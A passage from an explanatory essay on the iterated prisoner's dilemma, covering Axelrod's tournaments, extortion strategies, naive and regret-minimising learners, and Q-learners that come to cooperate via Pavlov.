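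Luck also played a part in tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the surviving Fortran code of the 63 programs was made to run again and the tournament repeated 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate related program by Otto Borufsen, which can break out of alternating retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem to play at random, won 31%. The program that Axelrod had ranked second came twelfth. Its code contained a variable that was never reset between matches, and Knight and colleagues could not tell whether this bug had affected the original result.

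### Mistakes and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs always made the move their strategy prescribed. Suppose instead that two tit-for-tat players each make the opposite move in 1% of rounds. After the first error, they take turns defecting, and each earns an average of 0.5 per round instead of 1. The next error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to lead to mutual defection.

If both players cooperate in a share *x* of rounds in the long run, then *x* = *p*C*x* + *p*D(1 − *x*), so *x* = *p*D/(1 − *d*). With a 1% error rate, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 0.99 after its partner cooperates and 0.01 after its partner defects, so *x* = 0.01/0.02, or one half. The answer is the same for any error rate above zero, because rarer mistakes delay the first breakdown in cooperation but also make each breakdown last longer. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players do no better than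 two players who choose at random, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also notes.

If both players forgive 40% of defections, one accident leads to 1.5 retaliatory defections on average instead of an indefinite series, and the formula gives a cooperation rate of about 98%. Two Pavlov players don't need this forgiveness because they return to cooperation two rounds after an accident.

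The table shows average payoffs per round in the running game without discounting. The first column shows the payoff when both players use the strategy and make mistakes 1% of the time. The second column shows an unconditional defector's payoff against the strategy when nobody makes mistakes.

| Strategy | Payoff to each of two players using it | Payoff to an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
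| Always cooperate | 0.99 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 0.01 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 40%) | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Pavlov | 0.97 | 1 |

Strategies that recover well from accidents also give defectors some benefit. With mistakes included, forgiving 40% of defections leaves a response difference of 0.59, above the 0.52 needed at a discount factor of 0.96, but forgiving half of them leaves only 0.49.

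Pavlov can exploit unconditional cooperators, an advantage that the table doesn't show. If a Pavlov player defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 2 and keeps defecting. A tit-for-tat player goes back to cooperating, so it never discovers that its partner would tolerate continued defection. This difference matters in a population because unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players, which then allows defectors to spread.

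*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes a similar cycle in simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy strategies with higher average payoffs. Strategies close to tit-for-tat displaced defectors. Forgiveness then drifted upwards, since it makes no difference to payoffs while everyone cooperates. Once it passed the limit of 1 − *c*/(γ*b*), defectors could invade again. The populations spent most of their time either near always-defect or near strategies that reward cooperation and mostly forgive less than the limit. They cooperated 52% of the time when the benefit was three times the cost and 98% when it was ten times.

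### How far Axelrod's result generalises

Mistakes also hurt tit-for-tat in the tournament. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% error rate to the second tournament, overall cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat no longer came first. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues say the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would probably have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

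The tournament's format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to recompute the result in two stages. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the group winners then played one another. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11% of the tournaments, while two other programs won 30% and 25%. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, but in the final it usually met only programs that never defected first, and it had no kingmakers to benefit from. Together, the eight programs that never defected first won 99.7% of these tournaments, so the case for not defecting first is stronger than the case for tit-for-tat in particular.

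Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many partners each outscored, which put tit-for-tat last. This is a weaker objection, because players in a repeated dilemma want high payoffs, and outscoring a partner has no value in itself.

A more serious doubt is whether tit-for-tat's success depended on the other entrants. Many people who entered the second tournament knew that tit-for-tat had won the first, and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies to the original 63, most of the leading places went to strategies that researchers had optimised by computer. These strategies cooperated with one another and seemed to exploit weaker partners. The best original program, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. Some of the more complicated original programs did better when there were errors, and the best of them came fifth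 at an error rate of 1% and third at 5%.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found that no single strategy did well across diverse conditions. The most successful ones reciprocated both cooperation and defection, and adapted to how cooperative their opponents were. The results did not support Axelrod's advice to keep a strategy simple and not to envy a partner's score.

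### How one player can fix the division of the gains

If your partner's response difference is above 1/2, you have a reason to cooperate, but you may still get the smaller share of the gains. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can set the ratio of the two payoffs, whatever the other does. This result applies to long matches without discounting, in which only average payoffs count.

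Suppose Alice plays a memory-one strategy against Bob. Let *v*CC, *v*CD, *v*DC and *v*DD be the shares of rounds with each outcome, with Alice's action first. She cooperates in a share *v*CC + *v*CD of rounds. Her strategy gives the same share in another way, by adding up how often she cooperates in the round after each outcome. Over a long match the two must agree:

*v*CC + *v*CD = *p*CC*v*CC + *p*CD*v*CD + *p*DC*v*DC + *p*DD*v*DD.

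Moving everything to one side gives

(*p*CC − 1)*v*CC + (*p*CD − 1)*v*CD + *p*DC*v*DC + *p*DD*v*DD = 0.

Bob's behaviour affects the four shares, but this sum is always zero, and Alice alone chooses the numbers that multiply them.

Average payoffs are sums of the same kind. Alice's is *v*CC − *v*CD + 2*v*DC, and Bob's is *v*CC + 2*v*CD − *v*DC. To earn three times as much as Bob, Alice needs her payoff minus three times his to average zero. She can ensure this by choosing probabilities that make the four multipliers proportional to the values of this difference in the four outcomes.

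| Last round (Alice first) | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Alice's minus 3 × Bob's | Divided by 7 | Alice then cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2/7 | 5/7 |
| CD | −1 | 2 | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| DC | 2 | −1 | 5 | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds 1 to the multiplier in the two rows where Alice cooperated, because the equation subtracts 1 there. The smallest divisor she can use is 7, since a smaller one would make the probability after CD negative. A larger divisor would enforce the same ratio, but she would change her action less often.

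Press and Dyson reached the same equation by writing the payoffs as determinants in which one column depends only on Alice's strategy. Alice can choose that column to make a determinant zero, so they called these strategies zero-determinant. A strategy that enforces an unequal ratio is extortionate, and the ratio, here 3, is its extortion factor. Against these strategies, as against any memory-one strategy, a longer memory doesn't help Bob. Press and Dyson proved that changing his strategy from round to round doesn't help him either.

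### Why it pays to give in to an extorter

Alice's strategy is reactive. She cooperates with probability 5/7 after Bob cooperates and never after he defects, so her response difference is 5/7. Each time Bob cooperates, he loses 1 in that round and gains an average of 2 × 5/7 = 10/7 in the next.

If Bob always cooperates, Alice cooperates in 5/7 of rounds. Bob then averages 10/7 − 1 = 3/7, and Alice averages 2 − 5/7 = 9/7, three times as much. If he cooperates half of the time, both payoffs are halved, and if he always defects, both get 0. Bob's best reply is therefore to cooperate fully, even though Alice gets most of the gains. With discounting, the ratio is no longer exactly 3, but cooperating remains his best reply as long as γ is above 0.7.

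With the smallest divisor allowed, an extortion factor of *k* in the running game gives a response difference of (*k* + 2)/(2*k* + 1). A factor of 1 gives tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs. A factor of 10 gives a difference of 4/7. If the partner cooperates fully, the extorter then earns 10/7 and the partner 1/7. As the factor grows, the difference approaches 1/2, where the partner has no reason to cooperate, and the extorter's payoff approaches 1.5. An extorter thus gains by reciprocating as little as it can while still giving its partner a reason to cooperate.

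When the response difference is exactly 1/2, a player alone determines its partner's average payoff. Each time Bob cooperates, he loses 1 and gets 1 back, so his average payoff is 2*p*D whatever he does. By choosing *p*D, Alice can set his payoff anywhere from 0, as under mutual defection, to 1, as under mutual cooperation. No strategy lets her set her own payoff this way.

Press and Dyson tested extortion against a naive learner, a partner that changes its strategy in small steps, each of which raises its own payoff. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortion factor of 5, and ten ways of choosing the steps. The learner ended up cooperating fully every time, earning 1.59 per round while the extorter earned 3.94. Press and Dyson had no proof that this always happens, but they found no exception in many more trials.

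A partner who understands the situation can also refuse to cooperate. Refusing lowers Bob's payoff by 3/7 per round and Alice's by 9/7, which may persuade her to offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal makes sense only if Alice is watching and might change her strategy. If she has committed to it, Bob lowers his own payoff and gains nothing in return.

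### Extorters in a population

Extortion works badly when both players use it. If Alice and Bob both play the strategy with factor 3, each must get three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both get 0. An extorter also gets 0 against tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the zero-determinant strategies that would spread in a population are the generous ones. A generous strategy ensures that either both players get the payoff of mutual cooperation or the generous player gets less than its partner. One example in the running game is a version of generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in eight. Each player's average payoff against this strategy and against the extorter with factor 3 is as follows.

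| | Against an extorter | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extorter gets** | 0 | 3/7 |
| **Generous player gets** | 1/7 | 1 |

When an extorter meets a generous player, the extorter earns three times as much. But against either kind of partner, a generous player earns more than an extorter would. It earns something against extorters, who earn nothing against each other, and it cooperates fully with other generous players. A single generous player among extorters earns more than the average extorter if the population has more than four members. In a population of two, the extorter earns more because it never meets another extorter.

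Stewart and Plotkin found this pattern in simulations where the benefit of cooperating was three times the cost and individuals could copy more successful ones. Populations of 100 that started with extortion and could adopt any zero-determinant strategy moved to generosity. When all memory-one strategies were available, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance. Extorters were common only in very small populations, as Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) had found in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*.

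In a large population, a generous strategy can resist every possible invader only if its payoff falls short of the full-cooperation payoff by at most about twice as much as its partner's does. For generous tit-for-tat in the running game, this means forgiving no more than about one defection in five. That is well below one in two, the rate at which a partner who doesn't discount future payoffs becomes indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This result assumes that payoff differences only weakly affect who copies whom.

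Tournament results also favour generosity over extortion. When Knight and colleagues combined the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament with those from Axelrod's second tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first and tit-for-tat came fourth.

These results depend on strategies spreading by imitation. Extorters disappear from a large population because they meet one another and because others can copy someone who is doing better. Bob faces only Alice, so he has no one to copy. If he keeps adjusting his strategy to raise his own payoff while she keeps hers fixed, he will tend to move towards full cooperation, and she will get the 9/7. Alice needs to know the right probabilities to extort him, but some learning agents that take their partner's learning into account discover extortion by themselves.

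## What makes a learning rule myopic

When Bob adjusts his strategy in small steps to Alice's extortion, he correctly assumes that her strategy is fixed. Two naive learners make the same assumption about each other, but it is false because both keep changing their strategies as they adapt to each other. People often call such learners myopic, but the word also covers agents with quite different limitations.

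### Impatience, naive learning and prediction without influence

An agent that correctly predicts how its partner will respond can still be myopic if it is impatient, meaning that it gives later rounds little weight. Suppose Bob plays tit-for-tat and Alice gives each meeting only 0.4 times the weight of the one before. She knows that if she withholds, he will withhold next time. She withholds anyway, because she gains 1 now and the 2 she loses at the next meeting counts for only 0.8.

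A naive learner may care a lot about later rounds, but it treats its partner's strategy as fixed. In the joint-projects example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a naive Alice would share with Bob. But she would have no reason to prefer tit-for-tat to always cooperating, even though always cooperating leads Bob to switch to always-defect before their next project.

An agent can also foresee that its partner will change without seeing how its own behavior influences that change. Suppose Alice has always cooperated and correctly predicts that Bob is about to stop sharing. She withholds throughout the next project and gets 0 instead of −10. If she had played tit-for-tat in the first project, Bob would have kept sharing, and she would have earned another 10.

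Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, built a learning rule with this last kind of foresight. Their players choose only how often to cooperate, without responding to earlier rounds. If you cooperate with probability *p* and your partner with probability *q*, the rule first predicts your partner's next step and then improves your payoff against the prediction:

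*q̂* = *q* + λ ∂*V*²/∂*q*, and then *p* ← *p* + η ∂*V*¹(*p*, *q̂*)/∂*p*.

Here *V*¹ and *V*² are the two players' expected payoffs, λ is how far ahead the rule looks, and η is the step size. The rule treats *q̂* as a constant when it computes the effect of changing *p*, although your partner's next step may depend on *p*.

In the running game, the prediction makes no difference because your payoff is 2*q* − *p*, so its slope in *p* is −1 whatever your partner does. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the slope is −1 − *q*, which does depend on the prediction. If both players cooperate half of the time and λ is 0.1, the predicted *q* is 0.35 and the slope is −1.35 instead of −1.5, so you still move towards defection, but a little more slowly.

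Zhang and Lesser wanted the players' strategies to converge. In some games, two players who follow their payoff gradients can circle an equilibrium forever, even though their average payoffs converge. Zhang and Lesser proved that in any game with two players and two actions, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if at least one player uses prediction with a small enough λ and the other uses either prediction or plain gradient ascent. In a prisoner's dilemma without memory, such players therefore converge to mutual defection.

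### Why naive gradient learners come to defect

When two naive gradient learners meet, the first player's update is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∂*V*¹(θ¹, θ²)/∂θ¹,

and the second player's has the same form. *V*¹ is now the expected return for the whole repeated game, so it includes all the retaliation that the current strategies prescribe, weighted by the discount factor. But the derivative holds the partner's strategy θ² constant, whatever the discount factor is.

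Suppose both players start with memory-one strategies that cooperate half of the time in every situation. Your partner's next move then doesn't depend on what you do, so each time you cooperate you lose 1 and get nothing back. The slope of your return is −1 for the probability of cooperating in the first round, and −γ/(4(1 − γ)) for each of the other four probabilities, where γ is the discount factor. This second slope is −0.25 at γ = 0.5, −2.25 at 0.9 and −6 at 0.96. It gets steeper because a more patient learner gives more weight to its losses from cooperating in later rounds. A naive learner can therefore have any discount factor, and from this start a higher one moves it towards defection faster.

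To see what happens next, it helps to look at reactive strategies in a long game without discounting. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derived the exact gradient for this case. Let *d*′ be your partner's response difference. If you cooperate in a share *x* of rounds, your partner cooperates in a share *p*D′ + *d*′*x*, where *p*D′ is its probability of cooperating after you defect. Your average payoff is then 2*p*D′ + (2*d*′ − 1)*x*. Raising either of your own two probabilities raises *x*, so both slopes have the sign of 2*d*′ − 1. If *y* is the share of rounds in which your partner cooperates, the slopes are proportional to

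(2*d*′ − 1) *y* for *p*C, and (2*d*′ − 1)(1 − *y*) for *p*D.

A learner comes to cooperate more if its partner's response difference is above 1/2, and less if it is below. If a partner's two probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the response difference averages 0 and is above 1/2 only one time in eight. Most learners who start at random therefore have partners who give them a reason to cooperate less.

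Reciprocity begins to form, but too late. Suppose two identical learners start with *p*C and *p*D both at 1/2 and take small steps. As they defect more often, *p*D falls faster than *p*C, so the response difference rises. The two slopes imply that (1 − *p*C)² + *p*D² stays constant, here at 1/2. When *p*D reaches 0, *p*C and the response difference are therefore both 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.29. This is well short of 1/2, and neither player ever cooperates first. If players sometimes cooperate by mistake, *p*C keeps falling slowly.

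The naive update leaves out your effect on your partner's learning, because it uses the derivative of *V*¹ with θ² held constant. The sign of your partner's slope depends on your own response difference, so you could make your partner learn to cooperate by raising that difference above 1/2. LOLA, the learning rule Foerster and colleagues proposed, adds a term for this effect.

Wolfe and Plotkin also simulated 2,500 learners who started with random reactive strategies and adjusted them in response to the whole population at once. The game had the same ratio of cost to benefit as the running game. When all the learners had the same learning rate, they quickly stopped forgiving defection and ended up always defecting, although populations with varied learning rates could avoid this outcome.

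Foerster and colleagues used naive learners as a baseline for LOLA. These learners had full memory-one strategies and random starting points, and at a discount factor of 0.96 they learned to defect almost always, whatever the previous outcome. Over 50 training runs, they averaged −1.98 per round on the paper's scale, where mutual defection gives each player −2. Learners that estimated the gradient from samples of play also averaged −1.98, so noise in the estimates did not cause the defection.

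This result comes from which strategies a gradient learner compares, not from impatience. At a discount factor of 0.96, grim trigger does at least as well as always-defect even when only one partner in 24 plays grim trigger. But the learner compares its current strategy only with slightly different ones, against a partner who does not yet reciprocate enough, so it never compares grim trigger with always-defect.

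Other naive methods show the same tendency. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) describes an experiment in which memory-one learners estimated their gradients from sampled games. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Across a range of payoffs, the learners cooperated reliably only where the game was no longer a dilemma, because cooperating was the better action even in a single round. The paper attributes this to constant mutual defection often having a larger basin of attraction, meaning that learning leads to it from more starting points.

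*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives a similar result for agents that learn the value of each action. If the agents' initial estimates are the values of random play, learning can settle only on always-defect, but more optimistic initial estimates can lead to Pavlov.

A cooperative starting point does not necessarily help. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several language models with a naive method in which each agent reinforced whatever raised its own reward. To make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma, they labelled the actions A and B and did not name the game. The models were inclined to cooperate before training, but their rewards fell to the level of mutual defection.

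### Regret, and why minimising it rules out cooperation

Many learning algorithms choose a single action each round and come with a guarantee about their regret. If *a*ₜ is your action in round *t*, *b*ₜ your partner's and *u* your payoff, your regret after *T* rounds is

max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ).

The first sum is what you would have earned by playing the same action *a* in every round against the moves your partner actually made. A no-regret algorithm ensures that regret per round shrinks towards 0 as the game gets longer, whatever your partner does. For standard algorithms, total regret grows no faster than about √*T*.

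In the donation game, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in every round when the partner's moves are held fixed, so the best fixed action is to defect. Defecting throughout would have earned you 1 more in each round where you cooperated and the same in the others. Your regret is therefore the number of times you cooperated.

If regret per round goes to 0, so does the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates. An algorithm whose regret over *T* rounds is at most √*T* can cooperate at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds. This holds against any partner, even tit-for-tat, against which constant cooperation would have earned a total of about 10,000 and constant defection earns a total of 2.

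A no-regret learner of this kind overlooks more than a naive gradient learner does. A naive gradient learner with a discount factor of 0.96 will learn to cooperate with a partner that always plays tit-for-tat, because the learner's expected return includes the partner's retaliation. Ordinary regret holds the partner's moves fixed as well as its strategy, so it excludes even the reactions that the partner's current strategy prescribes. Patience doesn't help either, since regret gives every round the same weight.

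Arora, Dekel and Tewari argued in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that regret loses much of its meaning when others react. Regret compares what you earned with what you would have earned in an impossible situation, where you play different moves but your partner still responds to your actual ones. An algorithm can therefore achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad, as constant defection does against a tit-for-tat partner. The partner defects in every round after the first, so cooperating in any one of those later rounds would have earned −1.

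### Policy regret and its price

Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret as a better measure. It compares your payoff with what you would have earned by playing one action from the beginning, with your partner reacting to that action. If *u*ₜ gives your payoff in round *t* as a function of all your actions so far, the definition is

max over *a* of Σ *u*ₜ(*a*, …, *a*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ).

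The table compares the two measures for 100 rounds of the running game against tit-for-tat.

| Your play | Total payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | 98 |

Against tit-for-tat, the two regrets add up to 100 if you cooperate in the last round and to 98 if you defect. You can therefore keep one low only by letting the other grow with the length of the game. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that this kind of conflict can also arise in other reactive environments.

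No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every possible partner, because some partners base all their later behavior on the learner's first move. Grim trigger defects forever after an opening defection, and another partner might defect forever after an opening cooperation. The learner cannot know in advance which partner it faces, and nothing it learns later can undo a bad first move.

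A guarantee is possible if the partner's behaviour depends only on your last *m* actions. Arora and colleagues' method divides the game into blocks of more than *m* rounds and plays a single action throughout each block. It then gives the block's average payoff to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, which chooses the action for the next block. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the partner reacts only to the current action, so the average mostly reflects what constant play would earn.

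Suppose you play against tit-for-tat and choose one action for each block of ten rounds. If you defected in the last block, cooperating in the next averages 0.8 per round, because you lose 1 in the first round and gain 1 in each of the other nine, while defecting again averages 0. If you cooperated in the last block, cooperating again averages 1 and defecting averages 0.2. Cooperating is better by 0.8 per round in both cases, so the no-regret algorithm must almost stop defecting. If the same algorithm chooses a new action every round, it must almost stop cooperating.

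Longer blocks show the partner's reactions more accurately but leave fewer decisions to learn from, so learning is slower. With the best block length, which grows as the cube root of *T*, policy regret can grow as fast as *T*^(2/3), compared with √*T* for ordinary regret. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. Arora and colleagues did not know in 2012 whether a better method existed, but a later lower bound, reported in the 2018 paper, shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general if its only feedback is the payoff of the action it took.

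The guarantee also excludes many of the partners that matter most here, because a partner who learns may change its behaviour in response to something you did thousands of rounds ago. Foerster and colleagues note that learning agents in effect have unbounded memory, and low policy regret is impossible to guarantee against such agents.

The 2018 paper also shows that if two learners both use no-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that a change in the last few moves barely affects what they do next, then neither has much policy regret. In the donation game, though, both learners still almost always defect. Neither reacts much to a few rounds of cooperation, so neither would have gained by trying it. The result uses a version of policy regret that replaces only a limited number of recent actions, so it doesn't account for what a long period of cooperation might have taught the partner.

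In other settings, other agents' reactions can help a learner. Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, give the example of a college endowment that repeatedly chooses a fund manager. If its algorithm has low ordinary regret and becomes more likely to choose a manager whenever that manager does better, managers who care about future business have a reason to work harder than they would under a guaranteed contract. Provided the managers do not respond to one another's actions, the endowment does at least about as well in equilibrium as if it had guaranteed the best manager a contract for the whole period. The algorithm does not look ahead, but the endowment benefits from the managers' foresight because the algorithm rewards good work.

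### Fictitious play and replicator dynamics

In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, a player counts how often its partner has taken each action, assumes the partner will keep acting with those frequencies, and plays the best reply. In the donation game, if the partner has cooperated in 80% of rounds, the player expects 0.6 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting. Defecting yields 1 more at any other frequency too, so a fictitious player defects from the first round. Like a no-regret learner over single actions, it ignores retaliation.

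A player could instead estimate the response difference by counting separately what its partner did after cooperation and after defection. A patient player would cooperate if the estimate was high enough. It would still be naive, because it would treat the estimated strategy as permanent. Foerster and colleagues make this point about methods that model an opponent's strategy in general. These methods can find a good reply to the strategy, but they do not address how the opponent learns.

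Replicator dynamics describes a population instead of an individual learner. The share of each strategy grows or shrinks in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. In the single-round game, cooperators always earn 1 less than defectors, so a share *x* of cooperators changes at the rate −*x*(1 − *x*) and declines towards 0.

When replicator dynamics is applied to strategies for the repeated game, the discount factor can determine which strategy takes over. If 5% of a population plays grim trigger and the rest always defect, grim trigger dies out at a discount factor of 0.9 but spreads to everyone at 0.96. The discount factor matters because payoffs include the later rounds of each match. But those payoffs depend only on the present mix of strategies, not on how the mix will change, so replicator dynamics is myopic in the same sense as naive learning.

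Replicator dynamics changes only the shares of strategies already present, whereas adaptive dynamics lets the strategies themselves change. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive dynamics to reactive strategies. Everyone in the population plays the same strategy, and a slightly different one replaces it if the new strategy earns more against the current one than the current one does. The population so moves along the same gradient as a naive learner playing against a copy of itself. With the payoffs of the running game, Mandal and colleagues' equations give the same path from random play to defection that the two identical learners followed above.

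This path is less certain when the benefit of cooperation is much larger than its cost. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, followed the gradient from 6,561 evenly spaced memory-one strategies in a game where the benefit was ten times the cost. At that ratio, a response difference of only 0.1 in a partner makes cooperation worthwhile. About 28% of the starting points led to full cooperation and 21% to full defection, while the rest ended in between.

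## Myopic learners that cooperate all the same

Naive gradient learners mostly end up defecting, but some other learners that also treat their partner as fixed come to cooperate. A few learn a reciprocal strategy such as Pavlov. Others cooperate only because both agents misjudge the payoffs in the same way at the same time, and they give a partner no reason to cooperate.

### Q-learning with one round of memory

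With one round of memory, a Q-learner in a repeated dilemma keeps eight estimates, one for each action after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, and usually takes the action that looks best. Q(CC, D), for example, is its estimate of the return from defecting after mutual cooperation and then taking the best-looking action in every later round. After each round, the agent revises the estimate for the action it has just taken:

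Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)].

Here *s* is the outcome of the previous round, *a* the action, *r* the payoff and *s*′ the new outcome, and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the value calculated from the latest round. With a small probability ε, the agent explores by choosing a random action instead of following its estimates.

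Like a naive gradient learner, a Q-learner can learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player, but it treats its partner's strategy as fixed. If the strategy is in fact fixed, Q-learning with enough exploration finds the best reply, but this is not guaranteed when the partner is also learning.

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites ran an early experiment on this in 1996. All their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had much more trouble learning to play against one another. The agents that did best had longer memories, kept their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer.

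### From always-defect to Pavlov

Bertrand, Duque, Calvano and Gidel proved in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can go from always defecting to playing Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. The two agents share one table of estimates, so each is a copy of the other.

The proof assumes that a patient player's best response to Pavlov is Pavlov. In a donation game with benefit *b* and cost *c*, this requires a discount factor γ above *c*/(*b* − *c*). The proof does not cover the running game, where *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, because γ would have to be above 1. Raising the benefit to 3 lowers the threshold to 1/2. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 2, and mutual defection still gives 0.

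Suppose γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1 and the agents do not explore. They have just defected against each other, and their estimates favour defection after every outcome. After mutual defection, they value defecting at 8 and cooperating at 5. After mutual cooperation, they value defecting at 18 and cooperating at 15.

| Phase | Rounds | What both agents do | Main changes in the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
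| Always defect | 1–47 | Defect | Q(DD, D) falls from 8 to 4.99 |
| Lose-shift | 48–53 | Cooperate and defect in turn | Q(DD, C) rises from 5 to 8.3, and Q(CC, D) falls from 18 to 14.9 |
| Pavlov | 54 onwards | Cooperate | Q(CC, C) rises from 15 towards 20 |

In the first phase, mutual defection gives a reward of 0, so each round moves Q(DD, D) closer to 0, the true value of defecting forever. The agents never cooperate in this phase, so Q(DD, C) stays at 5. After 47 rounds, Q(DD, D) has fallen below 5, and both agents switch to cooperating after mutual defection.

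The agents still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call this policy lose-shift. Each round of mutual defection lowers Q(CC, D), because it gives no reward and leads to a situation they value less. After three such rounds, Q(CC, D) is below 15, and both agents start cooperating after mutual cooperation too. From then on they cooperate in every round, and Q(CC, C) rises towards 20, the true value of cooperating forever.

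This path depends on the starting estimates, which have to be optimistic, but not too optimistic:

- Q(DD, C) must start above 0. Otherwise Q(DD, D) never falls below it, and the agents defect forever.
- Q(CC, C) must start above 9.5, the value that Q(CC, D) approaches while the agents alternate. Otherwise they never stop alternating.
- Q(CC, C) must start below 20. Otherwise it falls when the agents begin to cooperate, and they may go back to defecting.

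The proof also puts upper limits on the two estimates for mutual defection. In simulations that violated each condition in turn, the agents did not reach Pavlov.

When the agents explore, the proof guarantees only that they very probably reach Pavlov or lose-shift if the exploration and learning rates are both small enough. Bertrand and colleagues tested this in a game where the benefit was nine times the cost, with a discount factor of 0.6. Cooperation was common when both rates were low, but at an exploration rate of 0.2 the agents never learned to cooperate. Neural networks behaved similarly. They first trained a network against a partner that moved at random, which taught the network to always defect. The network then played against itself with less and less exploration, and it moved to Pavlov.

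Agents that share a table reach cooperation much more easily. When one switches to cooperation, the other switches in the same round, so neither gets the low payoff from cooperating alone. Agents with separate tables must happen to switch at about the same time. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which such agents moved between several strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

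Because the agents share a table, they also never see a round in which only one of them defects unless they explore. After such a round they would defect, as Pavlov does, but only because their starting estimates already favoured defection there. They learned to cooperate after matching moves but had no chance to learn retaliation. Even the proof for agents that explore depends on exploration being too rare to change their estimates for play after one-sided defection much.

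The example uses only the payoffs for matching moves, so the agents would follow the same path in the running game if all the starting estimates were halved. In that game, however, an agent gains by defecting against Pavlov. The condition on the discount factor rules this out by ensuring that retaliation is strong enough to deter defection, even if the agents did not learn this from experience.

### Cooperation without any memory

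Q-learners can cooperate even if they remember nothing about the last round. Such an agent keeps only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting, so it cannot respond to its partner's last move. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, simulated pairs of these agents in donation games with different ratios of benefit to cost. Defection lasted only when the benefit was small. Otherwise the agents mostly cooperated, with occasional spells of defection.

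In the running game, each agent gets 1 per round while both cooperate, and values cooperation accordingly. Occasionally one of them tries defecting and gets 2, so its estimate for defection rises until it starts to defect regularly. The other soon does the same, and both get 0. Their estimates for defection then fall quickly because the agents update them almost every round. But the agents rarely cooperate during this time, so their estimates for cooperation stay close to what they were when both cooperated. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both return to it.

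Each agent in effect compares cooperating with a cooperator to defecting against a defector, although it could always earn 1 more by defecting. The two agents explore independently, but their payoffs depend on both actions, so their errors are correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling".

They derived the conditions for cooperation using a continuous approximation in which both agents start with the same estimates. In the running game, the exploration rate must be below 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.29. At a rate of 0.1, and from suitable starting estimates, their equations imply that the agents prefer cooperation about 94% of the time. This share is the same for every discount factor, so the cooperation does not depend on patience. With more exploration, the agents learn the true value of defection and settle on defecting.

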